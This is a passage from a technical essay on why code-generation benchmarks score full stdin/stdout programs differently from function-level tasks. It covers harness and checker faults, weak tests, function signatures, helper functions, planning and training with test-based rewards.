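Contest programmers who want to read input quickly in Python often use `sys.stdin.buffer`, which gives the raw bytes without first decoding them into text. A real stdin has this attribute, but the `StringIO` object in the outline above does not:

```python
data = sys.stdin.buffer.read().split()   # fails on a StringIO stand-in
```

*Prompting fix to improve LCB score for GPTOSS* (wasiahmad, 2026), a change to NVIDIA's evaluation software NeMo-Skills, reports that this error was frequent when OpenAI's GPT-OSS models answered LiveCodeBench problems. The fix, merged in January 2026, adds a prompt that asks the model to avoid `sys.stdin.buffer` and `threading`. An early version made this prompt the default for every model. A reviewer asked whether it improved other models' results, and the final version uses the prompt only when an evaluator selects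 it.

With the new prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.0% on 315 problems. The report gives no score from before the change, so we don't know how many points the crashes had removed. The harness itself did not change, so another model's programs would crash in the same way under the default prompt if they used `sys.stdin.buffer`. If one in ten of a model's otherwise correct full programs crashed like this, its full-program score would fall by a tenth and its function-level score would stay the same. From the scores alone, the model would appear to have trouble reading input.

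Safety measures can cause similar crashes. Harnesses that run code in their own process usually disable functions that could delete files or kill other processes. HumanEval's harness also disables Python's `exit` and `quit`, which is harmless for its short functions. But a contest program that prints its answer and then calls `exit()` would crash in a harness that disabled the same functions.

Running programs in a separate process avoids these faults but can introduce others. A user, stovecat, reported in *Some test solutions do not return outputs in sandbox running* that the sandbox supplied with CodeContests captured no output from some correct Python solutions. The user tried one correct solution for each of 122 test problems, and 58 failed. The example in the report printed the right answer outside the sandbox, and the user suspected that the sandbox sometimes fails to connect to the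 program's stdout. The issue shows no reply, and the repository has been read-only since December 2024. Other users may not have had this problem, since the report covers only one installation. But running known correct solutions first, as Qing and colleagues did for EffiBench-X, would have exposed it before anyone scored a model.

### Correct answers that fail the comparison

The harness compares a program's printed answer with the expected text. An exact comparison would reject a correct answer with an extra space at the end of a line, so most harnesses allow some variation. LiveCodeBench's code removes blank space from both ends of each line and compares the lines one by one. If two lines differ, it compares the numbers in them, so `4.0` matches `4`, but the numbers must be exactly equal. If the expected answer is 0.333333333333, a program that prints 0.3333333333 fails, even if the contest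 would accept both.

The original APPS checker can accept wrong output. When stricter comparisons fail, it compares the sets of values on each line, ignoring order and repeats, so a program that prints `5 3` passes when the right answer is `3 5 3`.

Problems with several correct answers are harder to grade. Suppose the pair problem asked for the positions of any two numbers that sum to k. For the list `1 5 3 3 3` and k = 6, the answers `1 2`, `3 4`, `3 5` and `4 5` are all correct. If the expected text is `1 2`, a program that prints `3 4` fails. A checker solves this by testing the answer against the input:

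```python
def check(test_input, printed):
    n, k, *nums = map(int, test_input.split())
    try:
        i, j = map(int, printed.split())
    except ValueError:
        return False
    return 1 <= i < j <= n and nums[i - 1] + nums[j - 1] == k
```

Every problem with more than one correct answer needs its own checker, and a mistake in the checker causes wrong verdicts too. Function-level tests can also reject correct answers, for example when a function returns the valid pair `[3, 4]` and the harness compares it with `[1, 2]`.

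Jain and colleagues left problems with more than one correct output out of LiveCodeBench, along with those that ask for a data structure. Some problems with several correct outputs got through, and the errata page lists seven for which the benchmark accepts only one. The benchmark had 511 problems in May 2024 and has grown since, so these seven are at most 1.4% of it. Leaving such problems out also narrows what the benchmark measures, since many contest problems ask for any valid arrangement, path or schedule.

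EffiBench-X's checkers compare values instead of text, so they can also accept a different order where the problem permits it. But Qing and colleagues describe each checker as a function that takes two arguments, the expected output and the program's output. If the expected output is `1 2` and the program prints `3 4`, the checker can't determine whether `3 4` is also correct, because it has no access to the input.

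The validation accepts the comparison code for a full-program problem if a known correct solution passes all 100 tests. But a correct solution also produced the expected outputs, and if it is the same one, it passes even a plain text comparison. The check therefore doesn't show that a different correct program would pass. It also wouldn't catch comparison code that accepts any output.

The expected outputs can also be wrong, and then a correct program fails. *rStar-Coder* checked the accuracy of generated outputs on 64 contest problems with known solutions. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right. The paper's own method runs 16 programs written by QwQ-32B on the same inputs and takes the majority's output, which was right for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. With about 49 inputs per problem, the roughly 100 wrong outputs could all come from two or three problems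 or be spread over many more. The spread matters because a single wrong output is enough to fail every correct program for that problem.

### Time limits

A time limit on a full program usually covers starting Python, reading and converting the input, and solving the problem. When a function harness converts the arguments before it calls the function, the time limit may not include that work. EffiBench-X treats the formats more equally, because its function templates read from stdin inside the timed program.

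Reading from stdin adds little running time when the input code is well written, since Python can read and convert 200,000 numbers in well under a second. The added time matters mainly when the program reads its input inefficiently, which is a fault in the model's I/O code. Time limits are also fairly generous. EvalScope's *live code bench* set-up allows six seconds per test by default, and both the NeMo-Skills runs and All Hands AI's function harness allow ten. According to the LiveCodeBench README, scores vary by less than 0.5 points because of time limits.

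### Taking the code out of the reply

Models usually surround their code with explanation, so the harness has to find the program in the reply. Prompts ask for the code between delimiters, typically lines of three backticks. LiveCodeBench's extraction code takes the last delimited block, which works if a model writes a draft and then a corrected version. But if the reply ends with a block that shows the sample output, the harness runs the sample output as a program. If the reply reaches its length limit before the closing delimiter, the harness may find no code at all.

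Function-level tasks make extraction easier to check, because the harness can search for a function with the required name. A full program has no required name, so any block of Python could be the answer.

The reply format matters most for small models. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, tested eleven open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and on 150 problems from MBPP+. These benchmarks extend HumanEval and MBPP with more tests. They used the DSPy framework, which makes the model return its answer in labeled fields, and counted a parsing error when the answer was not valid Python or lacked the expected function.

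Models from the Qwen, Phi, Gemma and GPT-OSS families made almost no parsing errors. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 made them on more than 90% of the problems in both benchmarks, and its answer to one HumanEval problem was a row of zeros. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 also had a high rate. StarCoder2's developers trained it to continue existing code, not to follow instructions, so its failure rate may reflect the prompt more than its ability to write functions. A model with that many parsing errors cannot score above 10% in this set-up, however good its code might be in another. All the tasks were functions, so stdin was not involved.

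### Wrong programs that pass

A program passes if no test exposes its mistake. This version of the pair function keeps a set of earlier numbers, where the correct one keeps a tally:

```python
def count_pairs(nums, k):
    seen = set()
    total = 0
    for x in nums:
        if k - x in seen:
            total += 1
        seen.add(x)
    return total
```

Suppose a program is meant to count the pairs in a list that add up to k, and it gives the right answer only when every number is different. For `1 5 3 3 3` and k = 6, it returns 3 instead of 4 because it counts the last 3 once, although that 3 pairs with two earlier numbers. Tests without repeated numbers would not catch this error. A program that compares every pair is correct but slow, and passes if the lists in the tests are short.

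The AlphaCode paper measured how often this happens by taking 50 problems from each benchmark that its one-billion-parameter model appeared to have solved and examining one accepted program for each by hand.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong programs | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not reported |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
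| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The additional CodeContests tests came from altering existing inputs, for example by changing numbers or swapping characters. Altered inputs were kept only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. The added tests removed most of the wrong programs, but nearly half of the accepted programs were still wrong or too slow, probably because small changes to existing inputs rarely produce very large ones.

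These rates are probably higher than for a model that gets one attempt. The model wrote up to 10,000 programs per problem for APPS and up to a million for CodeContests, so there were many chances for a wrong program to pass the tests. Even so, weak tests probably made the gap between HumanEval and APPS look smaller than it was in 2021, since the share of passing programs that were wrong was twice as high on APPS.

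Newer models write fewer wrong programs, so fewer get through. *rStar-Coder* reports function-level scores on the original benchmarks and on the versions with more tests:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 86.0% | 91.0% | 74.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.6% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3% | 90.9% | 95.3% | 81.2% |

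About 6% of each model's solutions that passed the original HumanEval tests fail stronger ones. Scores are 14 to 16 points lower on MBPP+ than on MBPP, but MBPP+ also has clearer problem descriptions, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the tests.

Weak tests may also widen the measured gap on LiveCodeBench. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues used those. LeetCode doesn't publish its tests, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs, and for some recent problems they added inputs on which LeetCode's own judge had failed a submission. LeetCode problems have slightly more tests on average (19.0 against 15.6), but AtCoder's organizers choose theirs to catch specific mistakes. If the generated tests miss more errors, function-level scores are too high relative to full-program scores. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. Multi-LCB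 converts tasks to the other format but keeps the same tests, so this problem shouldn't affect its comparison.

Generated tests are often too small. When *rStar-Coder* had GPT-4o write inputs directly, none was larger than 1,000, although contest inputs often reach 100,000. With 1,000 numbers, a program that compares every pair makes about 500,000 comparisons and finishes in a fraction of a second. The paper instead has GPT-4o write a generator with an adjustable input size and a second program that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement. This method can still fail when a statement only implies its limits.

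Codeforces gets harder tests from its users, who can "hack" a solution that has passed the existing tests by submitting an input that breaks it. Each successful hack joins the final test set. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected such inputs into a dataset for testing model-written programs. Benchmarks that use Codeforces problems don't always include these tests. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, found that the public tests of one such benchmark, apparently LiveCodeBench Pro, differed from Codeforces' own and let some incorrect solutions pass.

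## What changes when the model must choose the program's structure?

In a full-program task, the model decides how to store the data, which functions to write and how they fit together. This freedom probably explains only a small part of the score gap between the formats, because the model makes most of the same decisions in many function-level tasks. Finding the right algorithm matters more. In a November 2026 experiment, several weak models solved almost twice as many contest problems when a stronger model wrote the plan. Encouraging models to use helper functions has had mixed results.

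### What a signature gives the model

The signature `count_pairs(nums: list[int], k: int) -> int` fixes the inputs and the result type before the model writes any code. The name also makes the model less likely to return the pairs themselves instead of their count. The model still needs the description for the input size and time limit.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) measured how much this information helps in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. They wrote 32 prompts for each of 221 functions from real Python projects, covering every combination of five additions: the signature, two worked examples, a list of available packages, a request to think step by step, and an instruction to act as a careful developer. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model answered every prompt three times.

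GPT-4o scored highest with the signature and the examples, at 57.5%, and lowest with only the request to think step by step, at 47.1%. The signature therefore adds at most about 10 points for GPT-4o on these tasks. The signature raised scores significantly for all three models, and the examples did so for two. The other three additions had no significant effect.

Without a signature, the functions crashed more often because the model had guessed the wrong number or order of arguments. A wrong function name did not cause failures, because the researchers changed each name to the expected one. A contest statement supplies much of the missing information, since it gives the order of the input values and includes sample cases that serve as worked examples. A full program should therefore lose less from the lack of a signature than these functions did. The tasks also differ from contest problems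 in that only 33 of the 221 functions were self-contained.

Descriptive function names help a little on their own. Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, replaced every function name in HumanEval with `foo`. ChatGPT's score fell from 65.2% to 61.6%, GitHub Copilot's from 46.3% to 42.1% and Amazon CodeWhisperer's from 31.1% to 27.4%. Each drop was only six or seven of the 164 problems, with one answer per problem, so chance could explain any one of the drops but is less likely to explain all three.

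They also tried the reverse, deleting the description and keeping the signature. ChatGPT still solved 22.0% of the problems, so a name and a list of parameters are sometimes enough to work out the task. But HumanEval had been public since 2021, so the tools may have recognized some problems. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives some support to this, finding that models became worse at predicting what existing code does when its names were disguised, even though the code's behavior was unchanged. The paper suggests that names can help models recall memorized code.

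None of these experiments removed only the type hints, so we don't know how much those contribute.

### When a signature gets in the way

Function-level tests call the function by its exact name, so a model can also fail by changing the name. *CRPE* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that changed the required name in 30 of its MBPP answers, for example from `check_Consecutive` to the more conventional `check_consecutive`. With the names corrected, the model scored 78.6%. It had failed 104 problems before the correction, so if the test set was the common 378-problem version of MBPP, its original score was 72.5%, about 6 points lower.

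*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) excludes MBPP from its evaluation because a model trained on code that followed Python's naming conventions had the same problem with required function names. A full program has no required function name, so it can't fail in this way.

A signature may also push a model toward a particular kind of solution. Khojah and colleagues found that prompts with a signature led to code that was closer to the human original but also more complex, with more "code smells" (patterns that often make code hard to maintain). They measured complexity and code smells only in functions that passed the tests, so these two differences may have arisen only because models solved more of the complicated tasks when given a signature.

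A full program, by contrast, lets the model use whatever layout it knows best. Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) found in *DecompRL* that only 65% of the solutions in the CodeContests training set contain any functions. A model that learned from programs without functions may do best by writing one block of code from top to bottom.

The stdin format also works in any programming language. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the same contest problems to train a model in both Python and C++, because neither the prompts nor the tests depend on the language. But test inputs and time limits often suit a fast language such as C++, so the report excluded a task from Python training if its Python reference solution took unusually long, which left 70% of the tasks for Python. A model that can choose its language could avoid some timeouts by writing C++, although benchmarks usually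 fix the language.

### Decisions that remain in both formats

Suppose the pair problem has many targets. The input contains n numbers between 1 and 1,000, followed by q values of k between 1 and 2,000, and n and q can each be as large as 200,000. The program must print the number of pairs for each k. Calling `count_pairs` once for each k could take 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion steps, which is far too slow.

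Because the numbers are small, the program can instead count how often each value occurs, compute the answer for every possible sum in advance, and then look up each k:

```python
import sys

def tally(nums):
    count = [0] * 1001
    for x in nums:
        count[x] += 1
    return count

def pairs_by_sum(count):
    table = [0] * 2001
    for a in range(1, 1001):
        table[2 * a] += count[a] * (count[a] - 1) // 2
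        for b in range(a + 1, 1001):
            table[a + b] += count[a] * count[b]
    return table

def main():
    n, q, *rest = map(int, sys.stdin.read().split())
    table = pairs_by_sum(tally(rest[:n]))
    for k in rest[n:]:
        print(table[k])

main()
```

The double loop takes about 500,000 steps, however long the list is. The algorithm depends on the limits in the problem statement. If the numbers could be as large as a billion, the table would be too big and the program would need another method.

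The two helper functions must also use the same data layout. Here `tally` stores the count for the value x at position x. If it used position x − 1, it would still be a reasonable function on its own, but `pairs_by_sum` would match the counts to the wrong values. For the list `1 5 3 3 3`, the program would then count the three pairs of 3s under the sum 4 instead of 6.

A function-level version of this problem might have the signature `pair_counts(nums: list[int], targets: list[int]) -> list[int]`. The model would not have to read the input or print the answers, but it would still have to account for the limits, come up with the table, and choose whether to write helpers and how they should share data.

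Contest problems involve more of these decisions than short function exercises do. Sharifloo and colleagues counted an average of 13.0 function calls per reference solution in LiveCodeBench and 3.1 in HumanEval, though the count may include calls that only read and print. On LiveCodeBench, failures were more common with more complex solutions, but no single measure of complexity explained more than about a third of the variation. The study found no clear link on its other three benchmarks.

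Many failures begin before the model has to structure any code. Sharifloo and colleagues found answers that mistook the task for a different kind of problem in 20 of the 35 LiveCodeBench problems that all six models failed. They also describe a HumanEval problem that asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair. All six models instead used the standard method for checking whether brackets are balanced, even though the problem supplies a function signature.

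### How errors compound

A program with more parts has more places to go wrong. If it has m parts, each part is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all parts right}) = p^m$$

| Number of parts | p = 99% | p = 95% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 90.3% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 81.5% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% | 34.9% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 35.8% | 12.2% |

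The program above has about four parts: reading the input, counting the values, building the table and printing the answers. The function-level version has only the middle two. If the model gets each part right 95% of the time, the full program succeeds about 9 points less often than the function. At 99%, the difference is only 2 points. Compounding errors therefore lower a strong model's score only slightly on contest programs, though they could matter much more in programs of thousands of lines.

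In practice the errors are not independent, partly because all the parts of a program belong to the same problem, which may be easy or hard. Suppose that on half of the problems the model gets every part right, and on the other half it gets each part right 80% of the time. On average it gets a part right 90% of the time, so the formula predicts that it will solve 34.9% of ten-part problems. The actual figure is

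$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8^{10} = 55.4\%$$

When problems differ in difficulty in this way, using the average $p$ in the formula gives too low a result. The curve of $p^m$ bends upward, so the average of $p^m$ over all problems is higher than the average $p$ raised to the power $m$.

A model also sees the earlier parts of a program when it writes the later ones. If it has stored counts in an unusual way, it can write the next function to match. Decugis and colleagues removed this advantage by having a model plan a set of helper functions and then write each one without seeing the others. Before any special training, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3 points lower with this method than when it wrote whole programs. The model's unfamiliarity with the method may also have contributed to the drop.

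The formula can also be too optimistic, because it leaves out programs in which every function is correct on its own but the functions don't work together, as in the example with the shifted counts.

### Using one function inside another

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested composition in *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* by adding a second, harder problem to each problem in two function-level benchmarks. The model must solve both, and its second function is supposed to call the first. In one example, the first function replaces one character in a string, and the second uses it to replace several. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the new problems, and the researchers corrected the solutions and tests by hand.

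According to the paper's abstract, o1-mini scored 96.2% on HumanEval and 76.2% on HumanEval Pro, but the main results table gives 97.6% for HumanEval. The comparison below uses the table. The "both right" column is the square of the HumanEval score, which is how often a model would get both functions right if the second were as easy as the first and the errors were independent.

| Model | HumanEval | Both right, if equally easy | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro, with one worked example |
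|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 95.3% | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 84.8% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeekCoder-V2 | 90.2% | 81.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% |

Compounding would account for only about 2 of the 21 points that o1-mini lost, but for 9 of the 15 that GPT-4o lost. Some of the remaining loss came from unfamiliarity with the task, since one worked example in the prompt raised o1-mini's score by 8.6 points. With an example, DeepSeekCoder-V2 scored slightly higher than compounding alone would predict.

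The second problems are also harder by design, which could explain much of the remaining drop in score. Separating difficulty from composition would have required giving the model a correct first function and asking it to write only the second.

GPT-4o's errors are some evidence that it has trouble with composition itself. Of its 41 failures on HumanEval Pro, 28 were wrong results and 10 were crashes caused by an undefined name. Such a crash can happen when a program calls a function that the model never wrote or wrote under another name. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 75.0% to 78.0% on HumanEval Pro and made no difference on MBPP Pro.

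The drop also appears on 57 BigCodeBench problems that Yu and colleagues extended in the same way. GPT-4o fell from 64.9% to 52.6%, and QwQ-32B-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 86.0% to 59.6%. Every task in these benchmarks is function-level, so reading stdin can't be the cause. The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published scores for the strongest models of 2026.

### Writing a whole class

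A class groups several functions that share data, so a model writing a class has to keep those functions consistent. ClassEval tests this with 100 hand-written Python tasks, whose reference solutions average 46 lines. Yu, Chen and colleagues report in *RealisticCodeBench* that GPT-4 solved 37.0% of the tasks in results from 2024. They also list a score of 20.7% for GPT-4 on EvoCodeBench, whose tasks include functions that depend on other code in a software project. A single function can be harder to write than a class if it has to fit into existing code.

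For newer models, classes are only slightly harder than functions. The table shows error rates from *CodeEval* (2026), published in January 2026.

| Model | Functions | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.5% | 20.6% |
| o4-mini | 12.0% | 21.1% |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so only o4-mini shows a clear difference. The figures also need some caution. GPT-4.1's overall error rate in the same table is 6.0%, lower than its rate for either type, so the two columns can't be simple failure rates that average to the overall figure.

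### Do helper functions raise success?

Programmers usually split a long program into small functions, but the evidence that this helps models is mixed. *MoTCoder* (2023) trained a model to break its solutions into modules and reported gains of 5.8% on APPS and 5.9% on CodeContests over earlier results, though the gains may not come from the modules alone.

Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, ran a more controlled test. They placed two solved problems in each prompt and varied the style of the solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo first rewrote single-block solutions to use helper functions. People then moved the helpers' code back into the main program, so the two versions differed only in whether they used helpers.

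On CodeContests, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 2.6% of the problems after seeing the examples with helpers and 4.4% after seeing the single-block examples. GPT-4o mini scored 14.3% and 14.4%, respectively. The largest DeepSeekCoder model did slightly better with helpers, at 9.4% against 8.8%. On APPS, scores were less than 1 point higher with helpers on average.

On APPS, rewriting the examples seems to have mattered more than including helpers. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder solved 10.7% of the problems with the original single-block examples and 12.6% with rewritten examples from which people had removed the helpers. Kang and colleagues think that side effects of such rewriting explain earlier reports that modular code helps. Their prompts showed helpers only in examples, so asking for helpers directly might have a different effect.

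Helpers may be more useful when a model can make many attempts, because it can then mix and match them. Suppose a program needs six helpers, and each attempt at one is right half the time. A whole program is then right only 1.6% of the time, and 48 whole programs include at least one correct one 53% of the time. If the model instead writes eight versions of each helper, it also makes 48 attempts, but each is much shorter. The chance that every helper has at least one correct version is

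$$\left(1 - 0.5^8\right)^6 = 97.7\%$$

Eight versions of each of six helper functions can be combined into 262,144 programs, and a computer can test many of them with little compute to find one that works.

Decugis and colleagues built their training method around this idea. Without that training, splitting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on CodeContests problems from 26.6% to 14.5% with the same amount of generated text. The table compares Qwen 2.5 7B's results on LiveCodeBench after this training with its results after a standard form of reinforcement learning. A problem counts as solved if any of the model's programs passes.

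| Tokens generated per problem | Standard training | Training to split into helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

The gains are much smaller than the example suggests, probably because a bad plan spoils every program built on it and different versions of a helper often share the same mistake. For one attempt at an ordinary contest problem, writing the whole program at once still seems better.

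### Does a written plan help?

Writing a plan lets a model settle the algorithm and structure before it writes code. On 315 Codeforces problems, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* compared code-only answers with answers that began with a detailed plan and a mathematical proof. With the plan and proof, GPT-4o's score fell from 46.0% to 36.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 62.2% to 63.5%. The paper suggests that GPT-4o often wrote a flawed argument and then followed it in the code.

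Formatting errors may have hidden a larger gain for Claude. When it wrote a plan, its answers with invalid Python rose from 9 to 31, and the limit of 2,048 tokens cut some answers short. The 22 additional failures are 7% of the problems, so Claude could have gained up to 7 more points without them. The tests were also weak, with at most three public test cases per problem.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had one model write a plan and another write the code. They used the 175 newest LiveCodeBench problems, which come in both formats. The plans described the data structures, control flow and output format, but contained no code. The table shows the share of problems solved.

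| Model that wrote the code | No plan | Its own plan | Plan by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 32.6% | 29.5% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

When the 14 models used their own plans, 6 scored higher and 8 scored lower. Most of these changes were under 5 points, or about nine problems. The researchers had turned off the models' optional reasoning modes, so all the scores are lower than they would be in normal use. A model that reasons at length before it answers may have less need for a separate plan.

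Plans from GPT-5.6 Sol helped far more. Even the very small Qwen3-4B turned them into correct code for half of the problems, so it can evidently write working programs, including any I/O code they need, when it knows what to write. The plans supplied both the algorithm and the structure, so the experiment can't show which the small models lacked.

The same kind of plan also helped on tasks with a signature. Wang and colleagues tested 217 function-level problems from Code2Bench, a benchmark built from recent code, and Qwen3-4B's score rose from 24.9% to 34.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans. This gain is less than half the gain on LiveCodeBench, but Qwen3-4B also had less room to improve, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself solved only 36.9% of these problems without a plan.

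## How do training data, prompts and running the code change the result?

Training has the largest effect. On Multi-LCB, where every problem uses stdin and stdout, one model solves 64% of the problems in Python and 3% of the same ones in Rust. Prompts matter much less for recent models, and most published gains come from prompts that mix format instructions with other advice. Running the code helps if a model writes many answers and a program keeps one that passes some tests. This added about 5 points on average for two models from 2025.

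### What Codex learned from

Chen and colleagues pointed out that most APPS test problems ask for full programs, unlike Codex's main training data. They collected that data in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which held 179 GB of distinct Python files. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB.

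This data didn't look much like HumanEval either, because it contained classes, configuration files, scripts and data files as well as standalone functions. Chen and colleagues suspected that the mismatch was lowering Codex's HumanEval score, so they trained it further on function tasks and called the result Codex-S.

About 10,000 of the training tasks came from contest and interview-practice sites, with each problem statement used as the description of a function. The sites often hide their tests, so the researchers built tests from the examples in the statements and found more by submitting wrong solutions. Another 40,000 or so tasks came from open-source projects. The researchers ran each project's own tests and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function that those tests called. Codex then wrote 100 answers to each task, and the researchers dropped any task it never solved, because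 the description was probably too vague or the task too hard.

Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one answer per problem, compared with 28.8% for Codex. Across model sizes, the average gain was 6.5 points at pass@1 and 15.1 points at pass@100. The extra training used less than 10 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for Codex. Training on tasks in a format like the test's evidently helped a lot, though the new examples were also cleaner than ordinary GitHub code, which may explain part of the gain.

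Codex-S was trained on contest problems that supplied a function signature and required no I/O code. The published APPS results cover only the ordinary Codex, so they don't show whether this training also helped with full programs.

### Training on contest programs

Early results from GPT-Neo suggest that extra training on contest problems can help. Before it was trained on APPS, GPT-Neo was far behind Codex on HumanEval. Afterwards, it about matched Codex on introductory APPS problems and solved more of the interview-level ones (0.57% against 0.14%). But both rates are tiny, and Chen and colleagues chose a temperature for Codex that favored generating many answers over a single one. GPT-Neo's extra training was also mostly on functions, since they make up most of the APPS training set.

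Newer training sets are far larger. *rStar-Coder* trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 418,000 contest problems with 580,000 solutions. The table shows pass@1 before and after this training. LiveCodeBench mixes function-level and stdin/stdout problems, and the other two benchmarks are function-level.

| Model size | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.5% → 40.1% | 70.7% → 88.4% | 65.2% → 74.1% |
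| 7 billion | 17.4% → 57.3% | 88.4% → 95.9% | 83.5% → 87.9% |
| 14 billion | 23.3% → 62.5% | 89.6% → 95.9% | 86.2% → 91.4% |

Scores on LiveCodeBench rose by 34 to 40 points, but better I/O code can explain only part of the gain. The training solutions came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and included its long written reasoning, so the smaller models learned to reason at length as well as to write contest programs.

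The 7-billion-parameter model made more than half of its gain with relatively little data. It scored 40.8% on LiveCodeBench after training on one solution for each of the 37,700 human-written problems, 54.7% with sixteen solutions per problem, and 57.3% with the full set, which includes many machine-written problems.

### Reinforcement learning with tests as the reward

In the training described so far, a model learns to reproduce solutions that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a harness runs them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) recommends tests as the source of reward because they directly measure whether a program works.

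In the *Co-Evolving* paper, Wang and colleagues have the model write 16 answers to each problem and give each answer a reward equal to the number of tests it passes. What counts is how an answer compares with the other answers to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the number of tests that answer i passes, and $\bar{R}$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these counts over all the answers. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of the rest. Limits on the size of each update and on the total drift from the original model keep the model from changing too fast.

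Suppose a model writes four answers to the pair-counting problem, which has ten tests. The last column shows the values if the reward were 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Tests passed | $A_i$ when each test counts | $A_i$ when only a full pass counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Correct but too slow for large inputs | 6 | 0.47 | −0.58 |
| Prints the count in brackets | 0 | −0.94 | −0.58 |
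| Crashes while reading the input | 0 | −0.94 | −0.58 |

When training gives credit for each test passed, programs with I/O mistakes get the least, because they usually fail every test. A program that is too slow for some tests gets partial credit, which helps a weak model improve step by step but also rewards an algorithm that a contest would reject. When training gives credit only for passing every test, neither slow programs nor programs with I/O mistakes get any.

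Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to write both code and tests, using 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems. Scores with one answer per problem rose by 5.3 points on average over five benchmarks. Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, gained only about 1.5 points, though it trained for 50 steps instead of 350.

### Function tests or stdin tests

A team that trains on test results must choose which tests to run. Wang and colleagues use stdin for every problem, so they need only one harness and one prompt, and the model always practises I/O code. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, who train models in several programming languages, also chose stdin because the same tests work for any language. But converting a function problem to stdin requires inventing an input layout. If that layout is unclear, training penalizes programs that use a correct algorithm but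 misread the input.

*rStar-Coder* keeps both formats, with a separate harness for each. Tests determine what its models learn from, even though it doesn't use reinforcement learning. For problems written by people, it keeps the QwQ-32B solutions that pass all the tests, or every attempt if none pass. For machine-written problems, it uses the majority's output as the expected answer and usually discards the problem if fewer than 60% of the solutions agree. This probably also removes many problems with an ambiguous output format, because solutions that print the same answer in different ways would disagree.

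*rStar-Coder* groups its training problems by website, not by format. Codeforces, where nearly all problems use stdin, supplies 46% of them. LeetCode, CodeWars and GeeksforGeeks, where most problems require functions, together supply 13%. The training data therefore includes both formats, but far more full programs.

### Does practice in one format carry over?

The HumanEval gains in the table above suggest that training on full programs also helps models write functions, at least partly. Most of the training problems were full programs, yet the 7-billion-parameter model failed about two thirds fewer HumanEval problems after training. But the training set included some functions, and the models also learned to reason at length, which helps in either format.

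OlympicCoder is closer to a test of training on a single format, because its developers trained it only on Codeforces problems. The 7-billion-parameter version started from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model as rStar-Coder-7B. The table compares the larger OlympicCoder with a DeepSeek model.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the starting point | 17.4% | 88.4% | 83.5% |
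| OlympicCoder-7B | 40.9% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| rStar-Coder-7B | 57.3% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 57.4% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
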